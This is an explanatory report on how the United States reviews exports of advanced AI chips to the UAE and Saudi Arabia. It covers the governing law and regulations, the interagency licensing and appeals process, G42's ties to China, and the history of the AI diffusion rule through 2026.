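# US review of AI chip exports to the Middle East, and the roles of Congress and the executive branch

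## Why does an AI chip need US permission to go to the Gulf?

Because the United States controls exports of advanced AI chips, a company needs the US government's permission to send them to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Saudi Arabia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives that permission, either through licences for individual exports or through a general rule that covers a group of recipients. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy advise on licence applications. Congress wrote the law under which BIS acts. These exports have been in dispute since 2023. Gulf buyers want hundreds of thousands of chips and US companies want to sell them, but officials and legislators in both parties have worried that the chips, or the computing power they supply, could end up serving China.

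### Chips and data centres

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. The leading designer is the Californian company Nvidia. Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its billions of internal numbers, which takes far more computing power than one chip can supply. Companies therefore pack the chips into servers, link the servers with fast cables and house them in a data centre. The industry measures a data centre's size by the electricity it draws.

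Nvidia sells the GB300, the main chip in the recent Gulf deals, in servers of 72. The analyst firm TrendForce estimates that each server draws about 140 kilowatts, according to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025), which is just under 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the servers for 35,000 chips need about 68 megawatts, before cooling and other equipment. As a cautious rule of thumb, then, 35,000 GB300 chips fill a 100-megawatt site. Some analysts assume more chips per site. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, uses roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt, or 50,000 per 100 megawatts.

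In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised one company each in the UAE and Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The sites under construction are much larger. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that Stargate UAE, a data centre in Abu Dhabi meant for the US developer OpenAI, will have 1,000 megawatts of computing equipment in early 2028, at a capital cost of $37.9 billion.

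### The statute and the regulations

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which President Trump signed in August 2018 as part of a defence authorisation act. It lets the executive branch regulate exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between users within a foreign country. The last two powers matter as much as the first because a server lawfully exported to Abu Dhabi can still be sent on to China or passed to another local user. ECRA also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish proposed rules and take comments before they take effect. Congress stated in the act that national security requires US leadership in science and technology. Both sides of the Gulf debate can cite that principle, since they disagree about whether selling chips or withholding them would preserve the US lead.

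BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter finds the item on a control list, then checks the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The EAR also cover chips made in Taiwan, because a "foreign direct product" rule extends US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology, software or equipment.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the current performance thresholds for AI chips in its October rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak rate of operations, in trillions per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip falls into the upper class of advanced computing items if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (roughly TPP divided by the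 chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. A lower class covers data-centre chips somewhat below those thresholds. BIS added the density test because buyers could otherwise have ordered more, smaller chips that together equalled the restricted ones. It also refused a commenter's request to exempt computers containing a single controlled chip, because exporters could then have used the finished computers to get around the control.

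The GB300's TPP is more than eight times the threshold. Glenn Lockwood, who writes on high-performance computing, lists the 72-chip server at 360 petaflops for training with 8-bit numbers. That is 5,000 trillion operations per second for each chip, which gives a TPP of 40,000.

Whether a chip above the threshold needs a licence depends partly on the destination's country group. A country can be in more than one group, and until July 2026 the UAE was in one favourable group and two restrictive ones.

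| Country group | What it marks | The UAE's position |
|---|---|---|
| A:5 | Close partners, with the widest use of licence exceptions | Member since 10 July 2026, with limits |
| B | Destinations eligible for certain licence exceptions | Member before the July 2026 change |
| D:1 | National security concern | Not a member |
| D:3 | Chemical and biological weapons concern | Member until 10 July 2026 |
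| D:4 | Missile technology concern | Member until 10 July 2026 |
| D:5 | US arms embargo (China is here) | Not a member |

Permission can take several legal forms. BIS grants a licence for a particular export to a particular recipient, usually with conditions, after the exporter applies and several agencies review the application. A licence exception keeps the licence requirement in place but lets the exporter ship without applying if the transaction meets terms in the regulations. BIS can also write a rule that removes the requirement for certain recipients, so that the exporter needs neither a licence nor an exception. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) draws this last distinction for the July 2026 rule, under which the UAE government and a list of named companies may receive advanced chips. Officials examine a licensed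 deal before the chips leave, whereas under the other two forms they judge the recipient or the type of transaction in advance and rely afterwards on records and enforcement.

### How the Gulf came under the chip rules

BIS first restricted AI chip exports in October 2022, targeting China. A year later it extended the licence requirement to all destinations in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. The change took effect on 17 November 2023. Akin's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls on Advanced Semiconductors* counts 24 countries in D:1 and D:4 and another 22 under arms embargo. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were covered because they were in D:4, a list concerned with missiles, so buyers there needed a licence for AI chips.

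On paper, the Gulf was in a far better position than China. BIS said it would generally presume denial for applications to export to Macau and the embargoed countries, and presume approval for other destinations. The presumption of approval did not cover Gulf subsidiaries of Chinese companies. For the lower class of chips, BIS created a licence exception that Gulf buyers could use without notifying anyone in advance.

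One reason for the extension was diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a user, place or use that the government has not authorised. BIS wanted to close routes through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties to the PRC". Chips are small, valuable and easy to resell, and the US government has few ways to find one after it leaves the first buyer's building.

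Remote access was harder to fit into export law because an engineer in Shenzhen can rent computing power from a server in Abu Dhabi without the chip crossing a border. BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. In 2023, it responded by controlling chip exports to countries where such servers might be located. It also asked cloud companies to comment on possible requirements to verify their customers' identities.

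Both concerns stemmed from possible military use. BIS feared that models trained on such chips could be used for unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition, hypersonic weapon guidance, cyber attacks and faster military planning. Commenters questioned this reasoning, which runs from chip to model to weapon. One argued that China's military systems mostly run on older chips made in China. BIS conceded that this was true of certain weapons but said that the most advanced ones, and the supercomputers that help design them, need advanced chips.

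Theft of AI models became a prominent concern later. A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file gets the result of the training without paying for it. A US company that runs its best model in a foreign data centre has to trust the people with access to the machines. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the broader AI diffusion rule, which limited how many chips most countries could buy. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving those who accepted security measures access to the models and large chip clusters.

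The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule, which left the text of the EAR broader than its enforcement. According to BIS in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the text requires a licence for the most powerful chips worldwide, but BIS enforces this only for destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5, with the same exclusions as in 2023, and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* traces the company requirement to the 2023 rule. That requirement covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary wherever the subsidiary operates. BIS explicitly names the UAE as a destination where the chip requirement remains in force, with exemptions for approved recipients.

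### The buyers and what they offer

G42 is the UAE's leading AI company. Its chair is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Its subsidiaries' work ranges from spacecraft to a national genomics project. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* identifies Khazna as the subsidiary that runs data centres and Core42 as the one that operates GPUs and sells their computing power. G42 plans to use its chips to serve large cloud companies, developers of AI agents, and customers in energy and health care, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025).

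MGX, a state-backed investment firm also based in Abu Dhabi, is a partner in Stargate UAE and an early equity partner in OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre programme in the United States. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that MGX also paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company with ties to the Trump family.

Humain is G42's Saudi counterpart and rival, backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. It plans to deploy 600,000 Nvidia GPUs across Saudi Arabia and the US (Middle East AI News, *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*), about seventeen times the number of chips in its November 2025 approval.

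The Gulf states offer the United States investment and energy for data centres. In March 2025 the White House announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in AI infrastructure, chips, energy and manufacturing. The UAE has also promised to match its own data-centre building with investment in American sites, and it reaffirmed that promise in July 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. US developers struggle to find enough power at home, while G42 and its American partners plan a five-gigawatt campus on ten square miles of Abu Dhabi.

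The Trump administration sees aligning Gulf countries with the United States as the larger benefit of the sales. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that they would make American technology the global standard before competitors caught up, and that American cloud companies would own and operate most of the computing power. Soliman adds that Gulf sites could serve customers in Asia and Africa from a location the US government has approved. Elizabeth Dent and Grant Rumley, in The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*, warned in 2024 that an overly protective policy could drive Gulf countries to the markets of US adversaries.

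Critics accept that the Gulf has money and energy but draw a different conclusion. Matthew Eitel of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, pointed out that US companies that come to depend on Gulf energy to train their models would give the Saudis and Emiratis lasting leverage. Senate Democrats objected that American developers cannot buy the chips that are sent to the Gulf. That objection has force only while Nvidia cannot meet US demand.

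### G42 and China

The most serious allegation against G42 is that technology from the company helped China improve its missiles. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that technology had passed from G42 to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company under US sanctions. The newspaper's sources said China then used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, Middle East Eye's account of the Financial Times report, said that the technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, that the UAE may not have broken any law, and that it was unclear whether G42 knew of the military use. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), from FDD, a Washington institute that favours tighter controls, called the report unconfirmed but urged the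 administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. The allegation does not involve a diverted AI chip, and the events predate G42's promises to leave China, but it bears on how far Washington could trust the company's choice of partners.

Concern about Huawei equipment in G42's networks was already shaping US policy by 2023. That year the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to assess G42, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Jerusalem Post summarised. He examined the company's leadership, suppliers and security practices, and Emirati officials eventually learned through him what Washington wanted changed.

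G42 responded by telling US lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese companies, according to Mackenzie Hawkins's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*. It reportedly removed up to $2 billion of Chinese hardware. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a binding security agreement that the two companies developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Smith has since said that G42 made significant progress in meeting US rules, according to Techzine's *Microsoft expands AI cloud with billions in Gulf region*, though he speaks for an investor in the company. Humain has publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment.

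Adamson (2025), in *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy*, cites a Bloomberg report that G42's Chinese holdings went to Lunate, a new investment vehicle also overseen by G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon. If the report is right, G42 has left China but its chairman still has interests there. Taking Huawei hardware out of a data centre removes one route for leaks whoever owns the shares, but it doesn't change the owner's incentives. Adamson also notes that 140 senior Emirati officials visited China in February 2025 to discuss investment, and that China is the UAE's largest trading partner. Supporters of the sales can use the same facts to argue for selling, because a country with that much business in China could buy from Chinese suppliers instead.

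The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. Congress has delegated control of these exports to the president through ECRA, and the president's officials decide whether assurances such as G42's are good enough. Congress can narrow that delegation or take it back, but only by passing another law.

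## How does a licence application pass through the agencies?

*Administration of Export Controls*, Executive Order 12981 (Clinton, 1995), sets the procedure officials follow when deciding licence applications, and BIS put its steps into part 750 of the EAR. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application, and a department that disagrees with the outcome can appeal up to three times, the last time to the president. All steps before the president's decision should take no more than 90 calendar days.

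The order is a president's instruction to his own officials. It creates no right enforceable in court, so an exporter can't sue over a missed deadline. Clinton himself amended the order three times. When Congress passed ECRA in 2018, it kept the arrangement and wrote one voting rule into the statute.

### From filing to recommendation

An exporter applying for a licence to ship AI chips must submit a purchase order or an equivalent contract, according to CustomsMobile, a site that republishes US trade regulations. The order can be conditional on the licence. BIS then registers the application by entering it in its electronic system, and the processing time is counted from that point. If an application has a serious defect that BIS cannot fix, BIS sends it back, and the count restarts from zero when a corrected version is registered.

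*Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) text of part 750 as of March 2026, sets out the steps after registration. BIS has nine days for its initial review. It checks that the exporter has classified the item correctly, asks for anything missing, and returns the application if the export needs no licence. Otherwise it approves the application, tells the exporter that it intends to deny it, or refers it to the other departments with its own analysis. Under part 750, BIS is to decide without referral wherever it can, but the other departments can review any application if they choose to. A department can also waive its review in advance for types of application that do not interest it.

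After receiving a referral, a department has 10 days to specify any further information it needs and 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite both the statute and the regulation that support them. If it misses the 30-day deadline or leaves out the legal basis, the rules treat it as having no objection. A department that is short of staff can therefore lose its say by missing the deadline.

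A review can take much longer than the official ninety days because several events stop the clock. It stops while the exporter answers questions and during a properly requested pre-licence check, in which US officials confirm that the foreign buyer exists and is reliable. If the buyer or its government prevents the check, BIS weighs that in its decision. The clock also stops while the United States seeks assurances from a foreign government about how the buyer will use the items. The State Department must request them within ten days of hearing that BIS needs them, and BIS must issue the licence within five days of receiving them, but the foreign government has no deadline for its answer.

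### What the reviewers look for

BIS examines the item, its intended use and the reliability of every party to the sale. Each of the other departments has its own main concerns under part 750:

| Department | Main concerns |
|---|---|
| Defense | National security, regional stability, encryption |
| State | National security, regional stability, nuclear and missile proliferation, terrorism, crime control, sanctions |
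| Energy | Nuclear proliferation |

BIS controls advanced AI chips for regional stability reasons, which puts them among the main concerns of Defense and State. Energy has less relevant expertise but the same right to review an application and an equal vote in a dispute. The departments can also consult specialist groups such as the Missile Technology Export Control Group, which considers applications for any item bound for a country of missile concern. Saudi Arabia is in country group D:4, the missile list, so the group could examine a sale of chips there even though the chips are not missile parts.

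BIS must review any available intelligence on an application, and it writes reports on how likely a foreign party is to misuse or divert an item. Under Clinton's order, representatives of the Central Intelligence Agency and the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on the committees that settle disputes between departments, but they have no vote. So an intelligence officer who believes that a Gulf company is still passing technology to China has to persuade one of the voting departments to act.

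According to the eCFR's *Regional stability*, the government's online text of the relevant section as of June 2026, reviewers consider whether an AI chip export could add to any country's military capabilities in a way that would upset a region's military balance, contrary to US foreign policy interests. This legal test is broad enough to cover the Saudi and Emirati armed forces as well as China's.

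More specific review policies tell officials where to start. Under a presumption of approval, they expect to grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, the exporter has to overcome an expected refusal. Case-by-case review has no such starting point. For the upper class of advanced computing items, which includes the GB300, the policy depends mainly on who will receive or use the chips:

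| Recipient or user | Review policy |
|---|---|
| Buyer in China or Macau, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second | Case by case, if the exporter supplies the required certifications |
| Buyer in China, Macau or another embargoed country, for more powerful chips | Presumption of denial |
| Company elsewhere with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau | Presumption of denial |
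| Data centre anywhere that will supply significant computing power to such companies | Case by case, since November 2026 |
| Other buyer in a Gulf country that still needs a licence | Presumption of approval under the 2023 policy |

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its presumption of denial for some chips bound for China and began reviewing applications case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to certify that the sale will not delay any order from a US customer and that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its US shipments. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen the people who use them remotely. The June 2026 text does not make sales to the Gulf conditional on supply to American customers, although Senate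 Democrats have raised concerns about the effect of Gulf sales on that supply.

The policy for Gulf buyers is harder to determine, because for almost two years BIS did not enforce the printed rule. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 gave most countries an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. BIS was to presume approval up to that limit and deny applications beyond it. At a TPP of 40,000 per chip, that is 19,750 GB300s. A country that gave the United States suitable assurances could have received up to twice as much, or 39,500 chips, enough for one order of 35,000 but not two.

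In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the diffusion rule's provisions, including those unused limits. It also restored the earlier licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The 2023 presumption of approval is therefore the best guide to how BIS would now treat a Saudi application.

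The November rule also applies to Gulf data centres that rent out computing power. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence too. The requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software online shops use to suggest products. A Gulf company's customers now matter to reviewers about as much as its ownership.

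### When the departments disagree

A disagreement over whether to grant a licence, or over its conditions, goes first to the Operating Committee. The committee has members from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and the Secretary of Commerce appoints its chair. The chair hears the departments' recommendations and anything the exporter wants to present in person, then decides alone and announces the decision within 14 days of the deadline for those recommendations.

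The chair is a civil servant employed by Commerce, according to an article written by a former chair and posted by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. The former chair, who took the job in 2015, acknowledged that the closed-door process does little to help companies judge which deals are worth pursuing, even when a new deal involves the same parties as an earlier one.

ECRA's one change to the voting rules applies at this level. According to the text on govinfo, the government's publishing site, the committee may settle a dispute by majority vote if it concerns certain jet engine technology, commercial communications satellites, or "emerging or foundational technology". The chair probably still decides AI chip cases alone, because BIS controls the chips on grounds of regional stability, and its January 2026 chip rule relied on ECRA's general powers instead of the section on emerging technology.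 LegiList's *Export Dispute Resolution Act* summarises a bill that would require majority votes on more subjects, including countries under comprehensive US arms embargoes. That category would cover China but neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia.

A department that loses has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials at the level of assistant secretary represent the four departments. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone properly acting in such a post, must make the appeal in writing and cite its legal basis. The committee decides by majority vote within 11 days. Only the head of the dissenting department can then appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, again within five days. The board consists of the four departments' secretaries and also decides by majority vote within 11 days. The department's head then has five days to appeal to the president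 in writing. If nobody appeals in time, the most recent decision is final.

Each of the upper bodies has four votes, so a department needs two others on its side to win. If Defense has only one ally, the vote is tied two to two, and neither the order nor part 750 provides a way to break a tie. The 1995 order provided for five voting members, but the fifth, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, became part of the State Department in 1999.

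Commerce chairs every level of review below the president. This gives it the most influence at the first level, where its appointee's decision stands unless a senior official from another department signs an appeal within five days. Defense can force a case to a higher level but cannot veto a licence. A department that wants a sale to go ahead can also appeal. If the chair refused a Gulf licence, for example, State could appeal to try to get it approved.

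### A calendar for 35,000 chips

Suppose a US company applies to ship 35,000 GB300 chips to a Saudi company with no Chinese owner. This example uses a Saudi buyer because approved recipients in the UAE have not needed a licence since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its rules in July 2026. Assume that BIS registers the application on Monday 4 January 2027 and that everyone uses all the time available.

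| Date in 2027 | Day | If the departments agree | If Defense objects and keeps appealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 0 | BIS registers the application | The same |
| 13 January | 9 | BIS refers it to State, Defense and Energy | The same |
| 23 January | 19 | Last day for the departments to ask for missing information | The same |
| 12 February | 39 | All three recommend approval, and BIS can issue the licence | Defense recommends denial; State and Energy recommend approval |
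| 26 February | 53 | | The Operating Committee's chair decides to approve |
| 3 March | 58 | | A Senate-confirmed Defense official appeals |
| 14 March | 69 | | The Advisory Committee votes 3–1 to approve |
| 19 March | 74 | | The Secretary of Defense appeals |
| 30 March | 85 | | The Review Board votes 3–1 to approve |
| 4 April | 90 | | The Secretary of Defense appeals to the president |

Defense's objection delays the licence by at least 51 days and leaves the final decision to the president, who has no deadline. To take the objection to the president, the department has to object in writing four times, and the secretary has to sign the last two letters personally. If Defense misses an appeal deadline, the approval stands.

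The deadlines move back if the clock stops. Suppose Defense asks on 20 January for a list of the Saudi company's cloud customers and the exporter supplies it on 9 February. Those 20 days don't count, so the departments' recommendations are due on 4 March and the last appeal on 24 April. If BIS also wanted the Saudi government to promise that no Chinese company would use the chips, waiting for its answer could add months. The 90-day limit applies whether the application covers 35,000 chips or a single server.

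An approval covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and the exporter must tell the buyer about any conditions. BIS can revoke a licence without notice, and a false statement in the application voids the licence from the day BIS issued it.

If the decision goes against the exporter, BIS has five days to send a letter explaining why it intends to deny the application and what changes, if any, might alter its view. The exporter has 20 days to reply. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the letter, and the exporter then has 45 days to appeal within Commerce.

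### Approving a data centre in advance

A company may buy chips for a large data centre many times, and under ordinary licensing each sale can require a new application. In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an alternative under which the government vets the data centre once and exporters can then ship approved items to it without separate licences. BIS (2024) described the aim as "quick and reliable" exports to trusted, pre-approved users. The new route extended a validated end-user programme that had served companies in China and India since 2007, according to Nixon Peabody's *New data center validated end user authorization* (2024).

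Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Data Center Validated End User Program* lists the detailed information that the government requires from these applicants. It includes the data centre's current and potential customers, its business with organisations on US sanctions and export blacklists, its physical and computer security, and its rules on which employees can reach the machines. Most of this information concerns remote access and theft, two risks that checking the chips' delivery address would not reveal.

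A separate body, the End-User Review Committee, decides whether to approve data centres. Commerce chairs it, and State, Defense and Energy are members. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-User Review Committee Procedures*, the committee must vote unanimously to approve a data centre or to add items to an existing approval, but a majority can withdraw an approval. On paper, this gives Defense a veto that it lacks over an ordinary licence. The committee has 30 days to decide after all its members receive a complete application.

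A member's veto can be overturned on appeal. CustomsMobile's *End-User Review Committee Procedures*, which reproduces the text in force in August 2026, shows that any member who disagrees with the result can take it to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy under the same procedure as for licences. The Advisory Committee decides by majority, so Commerce could appeal against a lone Defense objection and win with the votes of State and Energy.

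There is little sign that the route has helped data centres. Nixon Peabody noted that BIS had not publicly named any approved data centre when the programme took effect in October 2024. Three months later, the diffusion rule replaced the new category with two others. One, the National Validated End User, was open to data-centre operators in most countries outside the embargoed group, including the Gulf states, according to *New BIS License Types C76*. The formal rescission of the diffusion rule in November 2026 should have removed both categories. The review committee and its voting rules were still in the EAR in August 2026.

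### What the reviewing departments can see

The quality of the departments' advice on a licence depends on the information they have about the buyer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined this at the request of Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader. For *Export Controls* (2025), GAO's auditors interviewed officials at Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, read BIS's and Defense's written procedures, and compared what they found with the federal government's standards for internal controls. The audit ran from February 2024 to June 2025.

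The departments use two main computer systems. BIS processes applications in CUESS, its own unclassified system. It sends referrals to the other departments through USXPORTS, Defense's classified system, where they enter their recommendations. Defense officials said that USXPORTS was supposed to be the official licensing database for everyone, but BIS uses it only to pass applications back and forth.

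BIS keeps some of the most useful material, its reports on the reliability of foreign parties, on a classified website outside both systems. Other departments need BIS's approval to use the site, and officials at Defense and Energy said that few of their staff had access. Because BIS doesn't upload the reports to USXPORTS, an Energy reviewer may not know to look for one on a particular buyer. When the main question about a Gulf company is its past dealings with China, that report could matter more than anything in the application.

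Some officials told GAO that the gap had at times led their departments to recommend denial simply to start a dispute, because BIS then shares more information by classified email before the committee meets. A formal objection therefore does not always mean that a department opposes a sale. The tactic also takes up senior staff time on cases that departments might have settled with a shared file.

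GAO also reported that Defense officials had identified seven licences from which they said BIS had removed conditions approved by the Operating Committee. The officials discovered the changes by chance when they looked up old licences as precedents for new applications. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven. It said the conditions in three cases repeated assurances that the exporter had already given, and those in the other two concerned items or uses that weren't part of the sale. BIS relied on a memorandum it wrote in 2014, but Defense said that leaders on both sides agreed the memorandum did not let BIS act alone.

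If BIS's account is right, those deletions may have done little harm. But other departments can drop an objection in return for a condition, and they have no assurance that the condition will be in the final licence. BIS said that since 2023 it had agreed to send such conflicts to the Operating Committee instead of deleting conditions itself. The auditors pointed out that this would not have helped with Defense's seven cases, which had already been through the committee.

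The study is limited evidence about chips for the Gulf. It relies largely on interviews and does not estimate how often missing information changed a decision. The seven licences included buyers in China, India, Singapore and Ukraine, and GAO did not name a Gulf case. Still, officials from all three reviewing departments described the same problem with access to information, and BIS accepted that no single system held everything they needed.

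BIS and Defense each thought the other was responsible for part of the remedy. BIS suggested changes to CUESS that would let documents flow into USXPORTS, but said that improving USXPORTS itself was Defense's job. BIS had asked for $3.5 million in its 2025 budget to start modernising its systems, but Congress held funding at the previous year's level. Staffing was also tight. BIS processed 53 percent more licence applications in 2023 than in 2013, while the part of the bureau that handles licensing had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. The *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* lists about 30,500 applications in 2025, down from nearly 38,000 in 2023.

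GAO recommended that Commerce plan its workforce over several years, give the reviewing departments access to all information relevant to each application, consult them before changing conditions they recommended, and agree with them on written guidance about conditions. Commerce accepted all four recommendations in June 2025. That December it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further, and GAO lists them all as open.

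## What happened to the Gulf's requests from 2023 to early 2026?

When the licence requirement for Gulf buyers took effect in November 2023, BIS said it would presume approval. Six months later, US officials were holding up the largest applications while they worked out a policy. The Biden administration then limited how many chips each country could buy, and the Trump administration refused to enforce the limits. In May 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department did not announce approvals for G42 and Humain until November 2025, and public reports of the first deliveries did not include numbers.

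### The 2024 slowdown

By late May 2024, US officials had been delaying or not answering applications to sell AI chips to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar for several weeks, according to Bloomberg's sources in a report republished by AJOT, a freight-industry journal. The officials were focusing on high-volume sales by chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD, but they had not defined "high-volume" or set a date for finishing their national security review. They wanted time to decide how the United States should let advanced chips spread abroad, and to negotiate over who would manage and secure the data centres that train AI models.

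They worried mainly that Chinese companies would use the chips remotely. The Commerce Department said only that it was doing "extensive due diligence through an interagency process". Thea Kendler, who led export administration there, visited the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait that month to discuss the issue. The chipmakers could not sue over missed deadlines, so they could do little except wait.

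The wait for licences gave Washington leverage. G42 cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023, the month the licence requirement took effect, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Over the following months, access to export licences was a major part of the negotiations over Microsoft's investment in G42.

Biden's officials did approve some chip exports, issuing several licences for the UAE towards the end of his term. G42 also received licences in 2024. Microsoft (2025) described itself as one of the few companies to obtain licences for the UAE under Biden, and credited its work on the cybersecurity and national security conditions attached to them. It accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there, or roughly 2,700 GB300s. The A100 dates from 2020 and has about an eighth of the GB300's total processing performance (TPP).

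### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the policy that officials had been working on in its last week. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. The rule put countries into three tiers. It placed no limits on chip sales to 18 close allies and kept the strictest controls on China and other countries of concern. Most of the world fell in between, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Israel, India and Switzerland, as The National (2025) reported.

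A buyer in the middle tier could get chips in several ways. The White House (2025) expressed the limits in "advanced GPUs", meaning chips roughly as powerful as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The last column of this table converts these limits into GB300s by TPP.

| Route for a Gulf buyer | Limit in H100-class chips | Approximate number of GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Small order, with no licence needed | 1,700 | 670 |
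| National allocation | 50,000 | 19,750 |
| National allocation after an agreement with Washington | 100,000 | 39,500 |
| Company approved as a National Validated End User | 320,000 over two years | 127,000 |

An American cloud company could also obtain a trusted status that let it place up to 7 percent of its worldwide AI computing capacity in a country such as the UAE.

G42's most generous route was approval as a validated end user. The company would have had to make physical and computer security commitments that US officials could verify, and promise not to use the chips to violate human rights, such as by mass surveillance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, pointed out that an approved company's chips would not count towards its country's allocation, which gave foreign firms a reason to adopt American standards. A Gulf company could read in the regulations what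 it had to do to get more chips.

That route closed on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, when Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told his enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS argued that the requirements would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It promised one regulation to formally repeal the rule and another to replace it.

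Both took much longer than the announcement implied. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The formal repeal came only in November 2026, in the rule that also dealt with remote access. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reported the repeal to investors. The "carve-out" for American cloud companies in its headline referred to exemptions in five countries outside the Gulf.

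For eighteen months, the caps remained law although the government had announced it would not enforce them. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO whether Commerce could do this by press release. Commerce argued that it had only announced the start of a rulemaking and explained how it would use its discretion. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not yet a final action. But it concluded that the order not to enforce was itself a rule, because it set aside an entire regulation for everyone at once, and that Commerce should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. Commerce had weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". GAO issued its opinion a year after the announcement, and BIS still did not enforce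 the caps.

Gulf buyers still needed licenses after the caps were dropped, because BIS kept enforcing the 2023 requirement. They could now hope for far more chips, but had to negotiate the terms of each approval with officials.

### The plan for Abu Dhabi

The new administration was already negotiating a much larger supply for the UAE. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported on 13 May that the draft deal would let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. One-fifth would go to G42, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. At 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, three years of imports at that rate would fill about 4.3 gigawatts of data centre capacity.

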